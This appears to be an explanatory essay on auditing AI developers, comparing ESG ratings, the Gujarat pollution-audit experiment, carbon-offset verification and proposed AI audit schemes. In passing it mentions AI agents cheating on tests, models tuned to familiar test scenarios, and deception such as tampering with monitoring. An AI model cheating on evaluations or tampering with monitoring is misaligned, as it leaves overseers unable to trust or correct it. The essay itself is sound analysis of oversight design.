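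A narrow behavioural test, such as the Frontier Hazard Tracker (December 2026) from the security company Gray Swan, works differently. Such a test might put every developer's AI agents through the same scenarios and count how often each one cheats. It could find that one of a company's models rarely cheats and another often does, a difference that a single grade for the company would not show.

A test that scores cheating is much closer to the standardized public tests that Kai-Fu Lee wanted from his watchdog. Scope and weight matter less because the score covers one kind of behaviour. Measurement still matters because another tester could define cheating differently or choose scenarios that suit a different model. However, two testers who disagree can run each other's scenarios to find out why, which may not be possible for two panels that disagree about governance. A low cheating rate doesn't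 show whether the company would delay a dangerous release, and developers can train their models to do well on familiar scenarios.

### Whether shareholders act

Kai-Fu Lee's proposal depended on shareholders who "started to care", and many have cared enough to vote for disclosure about AI. In 2024 a US union federation asked Apple and Netflix to report on their use of AI and any ethical guidelines for it, and its proposals won about 37% and 43% of the votes. These are high figures for proposals that management opposed, but both failed, and they asked only for a report. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold special shares that give them a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can't outvote them.

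Shareholders can also sell. *The Economic Impact of ESG Ratings* (Berg, Heeb and Kölbel, 2022) found that when MSCI downgraded a company's ESG rating, ESG funds gradually reduced their holdings and the company's share price suffered. But companies didn't significantly change their capital spending in response to rating changes, and they adjusted their conduct only on governance, not on environmental or social matters. Disagreement among raters may be part of the reason, since a company that improves its score with one rater may gain nothing with another.

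Compulsory reporting can change companies' behaviour even without a rating. *ESG*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, cites studies in which it did, but adds that disclosing executives' pay has done little to restrain that pay. Some ratings have had an effect too. *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) found that companies with poor environmental ratings from KLD later improved their environmental performance more than other companies did, especially in highly regulated industries. Bad ratings therefore seem to have worked best alongside regulation, which weakens the hope that watchdogs could work better than it.

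## When an audit becomes cheap talk or a rubber stamp

Raji and colleagues think ESG is a popular but bad model for AI audits, partly because it is so broad. When an auditor certifies something that broad, readers can't tell what the auditor looked at, so they learn little from the certificate. Raji and colleagues expect audits of "AI ethics", which is just as broad, to have the same problem. They add that companies often choose and pay their auditors, who then have a reason to please them.

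The weakest step in the argument is the one from a broad label to an unclear audit. An auditor of a cement maker's ESG report can check a few particular figures and list them in the opinion. The company misleads readers if it then advertises the whole report as assured. Raji and colleagues cite a 2012 study of climate disclosures in which some companies gave hard numbers, others boilerplate and others nothing. This is evidence that reporting was uneven, but it doesn't show that audits are worthless. Most of the studies they discuss in detail cover other subjects, such as car inspections and restaurant hygiene.

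Narrow tests can mislead in the same way. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, claimed the software was "100% accurate across all demographic groups", based on a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim didn't address the main complaint about the company, which was how it had obtained its photographs of faces.

### Two ways for an audit to fail

Cheap talk and rubber-stamping, which Raji and colleagues mention in the same sentence, are different problems. A company's statement that "we are committed to responsible AI" is cheap talk because no evidence could show that it is false, so even a careful auditor can't test it. Anyone with the right equipment can check a factory's claim that its chimney emits less than 150 milligrams of dust per cubic metre, but an auditor who approves nearly every factory is a rubber stamp and tells readers almost nothing.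 More specific claims remedy cheap talk, but rubber-stamping will continue unless auditors have a reason to withhold approval.

Bayes' rule shows how little a rubber stamp is worth. Suppose half of all companies are safe and 95% of the safe ones pass their audit. If *f* is the share of unsafe companies that also pass, the probability that a company with a pass is safe is:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × *f*)

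If 90% of unsafe companies pass, the probability that a company that passes is safe is 0.475 / 0.925, or 51%, barely better than the 50% that readers started with. If only 20% of unsafe companies pass, it is 0.475 / 0.575, or 83%. Failing the more lenient audit, which 90% of unsafe companies pass, would lower the probability of safety to 33%, but only 7.5% of companies fail it.

A high pass rate doesn't prove that an auditor is lenient, since most companies may deserve to pass. To find out, someone has to check independently whether they do.

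### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) examines pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably didn't take all the readings.

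The researchers sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements without warning. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for dust, but 59% of the engineers' readings were over it. If the engineers were right, at least 88% of the plants over the limit had passed, which is very close to the lenient audit in the example above. A pass therefore raised the probability that a plant was within the limit from 41% to at most 44%. Day-to-day variation in emissions can't explain why 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'.

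For two years, about half of the 473 plants in the study had a different system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool, which they had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the more accurate auditors earned more.

These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants reduced it most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new system. This suggests that the incentives made the difference, not the choice of auditors.

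Raji and colleagues attribute the improvement to the change in who paid the auditors, but the experiment changed four things at once, so it can't separate their effects. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, if nobody rechecked the readings, a plant could still bribe an auditor who received a higher official fee. The plants also had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity at about 10% of them in the year before the study.

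The old system already had some of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had to renew their certificate from the regulator every two years, and they could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. These rules did not keep auditors honest while the plants chose and paid them. According to 3ie, which helped fund the study, the regulator responded by changing its rules to make audits independent.

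### Factories and hiring software

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions, which are part of ESG, at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the supplier before, or when the team had less training. Nobody repeated these audits to check the results, so the suppliers that paid may have been better run. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, but it covers 66 countries.

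One of the worst failures happened despite a precise standard. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. The standard prohibits both, and locked exits are among the easiest violations to check for.

Raji and colleagues describe two hiring-software audits that the vendors largely controlled. HireVue, which sells automated job interviews, hired the consultancy ORCAA. The audit covered the documentation for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. HireVue handled the publicity and made people sign a non-disclosure agreement before reading the report. Pymetrics, another vendor, helped decide what questions the auditors would ask in its "cooperative audit". Neither example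 shows that the software was biased, but a job applicant could learn very little from either audit.

### Five features of a better audit

Raji and colleagues conclude that the design of the whole audit system matters more than whether audits take place. They divide the design into five features:

| Feature | Some of the evidence | What they recommend for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Targets and scope | Complaints about nursing homes predicted the results of later inspections, but people in poorer areas complain less about problems in their streets | A national system for reporting incidents, and narrow questions such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular housing law |
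| Independence | Car owners who can choose their inspector choose lenient ones | A regulator or accreditation body that chooses the auditor, or a central fund that pays |
| Access | Factory audits missed major violations, partly because managers screened what the auditors saw | Controlled access for vetted auditors, for example through an interface that lets them test a model without copying it |
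| Professional standards | Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code | Training, common standards and accreditation, which should also be open to journalists and campaigners |
| Action after the audit | Publishing food inspection results improved compliance in one study but not in others | A register of all audit reports, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved readers |

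They consider lack of access the most serious weakness in current AI auditing, but suspect that access may help only if the auditor is independent. The Gujarat auditors could enter the plants and measure whatever they needed, yet many still reported false figures.

### Scope or incentives

Carbon offsets are a useful test of whether scope or incentives make audits fail, because the auditor only has to verify a number. A project claims to have cut emissions by a certain number of tonnes, and a company elsewhere buys the credit instead of cutting its own emissions. Developers hire and pay the auditors, who also need accreditation from the registry that certifies the project, according to Mongabay's *Independent auditors overvalue credits of carbon projects study finds* (2025).

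Giles and Coglianese write in *Auditors can't save carbon offsets* (2025) that most of the carbon offset projects that researchers have examined closely greatly exaggerated their benefits. More than 80% of the credits issued might not represent real reductions. They blame the auditors' "economic incentives and an unconscious bias" (Bloomberg Law, *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets*, 2025). Verra, the largest registry, objected to their research, but they reply in *Caveat emptor* (reddmonitor) that Verra didn't dispute the auditors' conflict of interest.

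Their study examined 95 Verra projects that earlier research had found to overstate their benefits, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025). It therefore shows that auditors let bad projects through, but not how many they stopped. The number of tonnes also depends on what would have happened without the project, such as how much forest the owner would have cut down. Nobody can observe that, so even an honest auditor could get the number badly wrong.

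Gujarat is a cleaner test because engineers can measure the dust in a chimney, and auditors reported more honestly when their incentives changed but the scope did not. Bad incentives are therefore enough to ruin a narrow audit, though they don't ruin every audit. Platforms also choose and pay their DSA auditors, yet most of the first opinions were negative, perhaps because the European Commission reads the reports and can fine the platforms.

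New York City's law on hiring algorithms shows that a narrow audit can also fail because nobody sees it. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that employers who use such software must have an independent auditor compare how often it selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

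*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring for New York City's bias audit law to apply, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law. Employers with bad impact ratios have the most reason not to publish, so the published results may look better than the results overall.

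Emissions disclosure has worked well, however. In 2013, Britain made listed companies include their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) found that the affected companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that emissions from US facilities fell by 7.9% after the government began publishing them, and found evidence that companies compared themselves with their peers.

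These results suggest that not all of ESG is cheap talk. But neither country required companies to hire an outside auditor for the figures, so the studies are better evidence for specific, compulsory reports than for assurance opinions. AI developers also have few measures as uniform as a tonne of carbon dioxide.

### A board to keep the standards current

A precise test of an AI system can quickly go out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that in less than a year, ChatGPT gained new underlying models and the ability to read and create images. They argue that a growing number of inconsistent, fixed standards does harm. Companies aim to get just under any numerical limit, and a model may have seen a published test during training. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising the standards, similar to the one accounting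 has.

They want auditors to examine the whole process of building a system, including the training data, the company's management and its safety culture. This would catch problems that tests of the finished model miss, but safety culture is close to the kind of broad subject Raji and colleagues warn about. Two auditors could read the same staff survey and disagree about what it shows.

Their rules on access and publication are more specific. Auditors could work inside the company under confidentiality agreements, but the agreements would be public, so readers would know what the auditors may not say. Auditors would also report serious failures that the company had already fixed. If a company submits an unsafe model and repairs it during the audit, readers should know that the company's own checks missed the problem.

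Manheim and colleagues don't propose a way to pay auditors, and they accept that a board alone would not stop the industry from capturing the process. This is a large gap. Everyone in Gujarat knew the dust limit, and a better-written limit would not have made the auditors report dust levels honestly.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

AVERI, an AI auditing non-profit, and co-authors from many other organizations published a more detailed design in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine the most advanced developers as whole companies. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

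Their reason for such a broad scope is that an audit can be right about one product and still mislead readers about the company. An auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot is safe while staff use a more dangerous model internally. To prevent confusion about what the auditor checked, each report would state its scope, its exclusions and one of four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditors do | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
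|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Test one system for a few weeks and rely heavily on the company's statements | Differences between written policy and practice, and anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading internal records and interviewing staff | Problems in systems they didn't sample, and secret training runs | $1 million or more |
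| 3. High | Monitor the company for years with full access to its models | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Check continuously, including the hardware, on the assumption that the company may cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

This makes the scope clearer than a general certificate would, because a reader can see what a pass doesn't cover. But the levels can't replace criteria, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no generally accepted, detailed criteria exist for these audits. Auditors would have to combine laws, industry practice and the company's own commitments, as the DSA auditors did.

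In January, Brundage and colleagues thought that only the first level was achievable, and they expected the second to be achievable by mid-2026. They count a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, among the earliest first-level audits. METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models and saw an unredacted version of a relevant document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable without revealing what they hid.

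The proposal is weakest on payment. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they audit may become rubber stamps. They suggest that insurers, a fund run by a regulator or an industry levy could pay instead, without choosing between them. The proposal would require someone other than the audited company to pay only at the third level and above. At the two lower levels, readers would have to rely on safeguards such as disclosed conflicts of interest and fees that don't depend on the result. The evidence from Gujarat suggests such safeguards may not be enough, especially if nobody repeats the auditor's tests. Brundage and colleagues do propose an official body to inspect the auditors, and it could repeat those tests.

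They are more lenient about publication than Manheim and colleagues. The company's board, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, but the public might get only a summary that the company wrote and the auditor confirmed was fair. The company could also fix problems before publication. That makes it more willing to cooperate, but readers of the summary might never learn how many problems the auditor had found.

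### What the law requires of frontier developers

Current law requires much less than either design. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but not to undergo an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. According to Brundage and colleagues, laws of this kind mostly require companies to have a safety policy, with few rules about how good it must be. A developer can therefore comply with a policy that is close to cheap talk, although critics can at least point this out because the policy is public.

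The EU goes further with its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits signatories to independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed by January. The DSA audits of ChatGPT will cover OpenAI's duties as a search engine provider, but not its conduct as a frontier developer.
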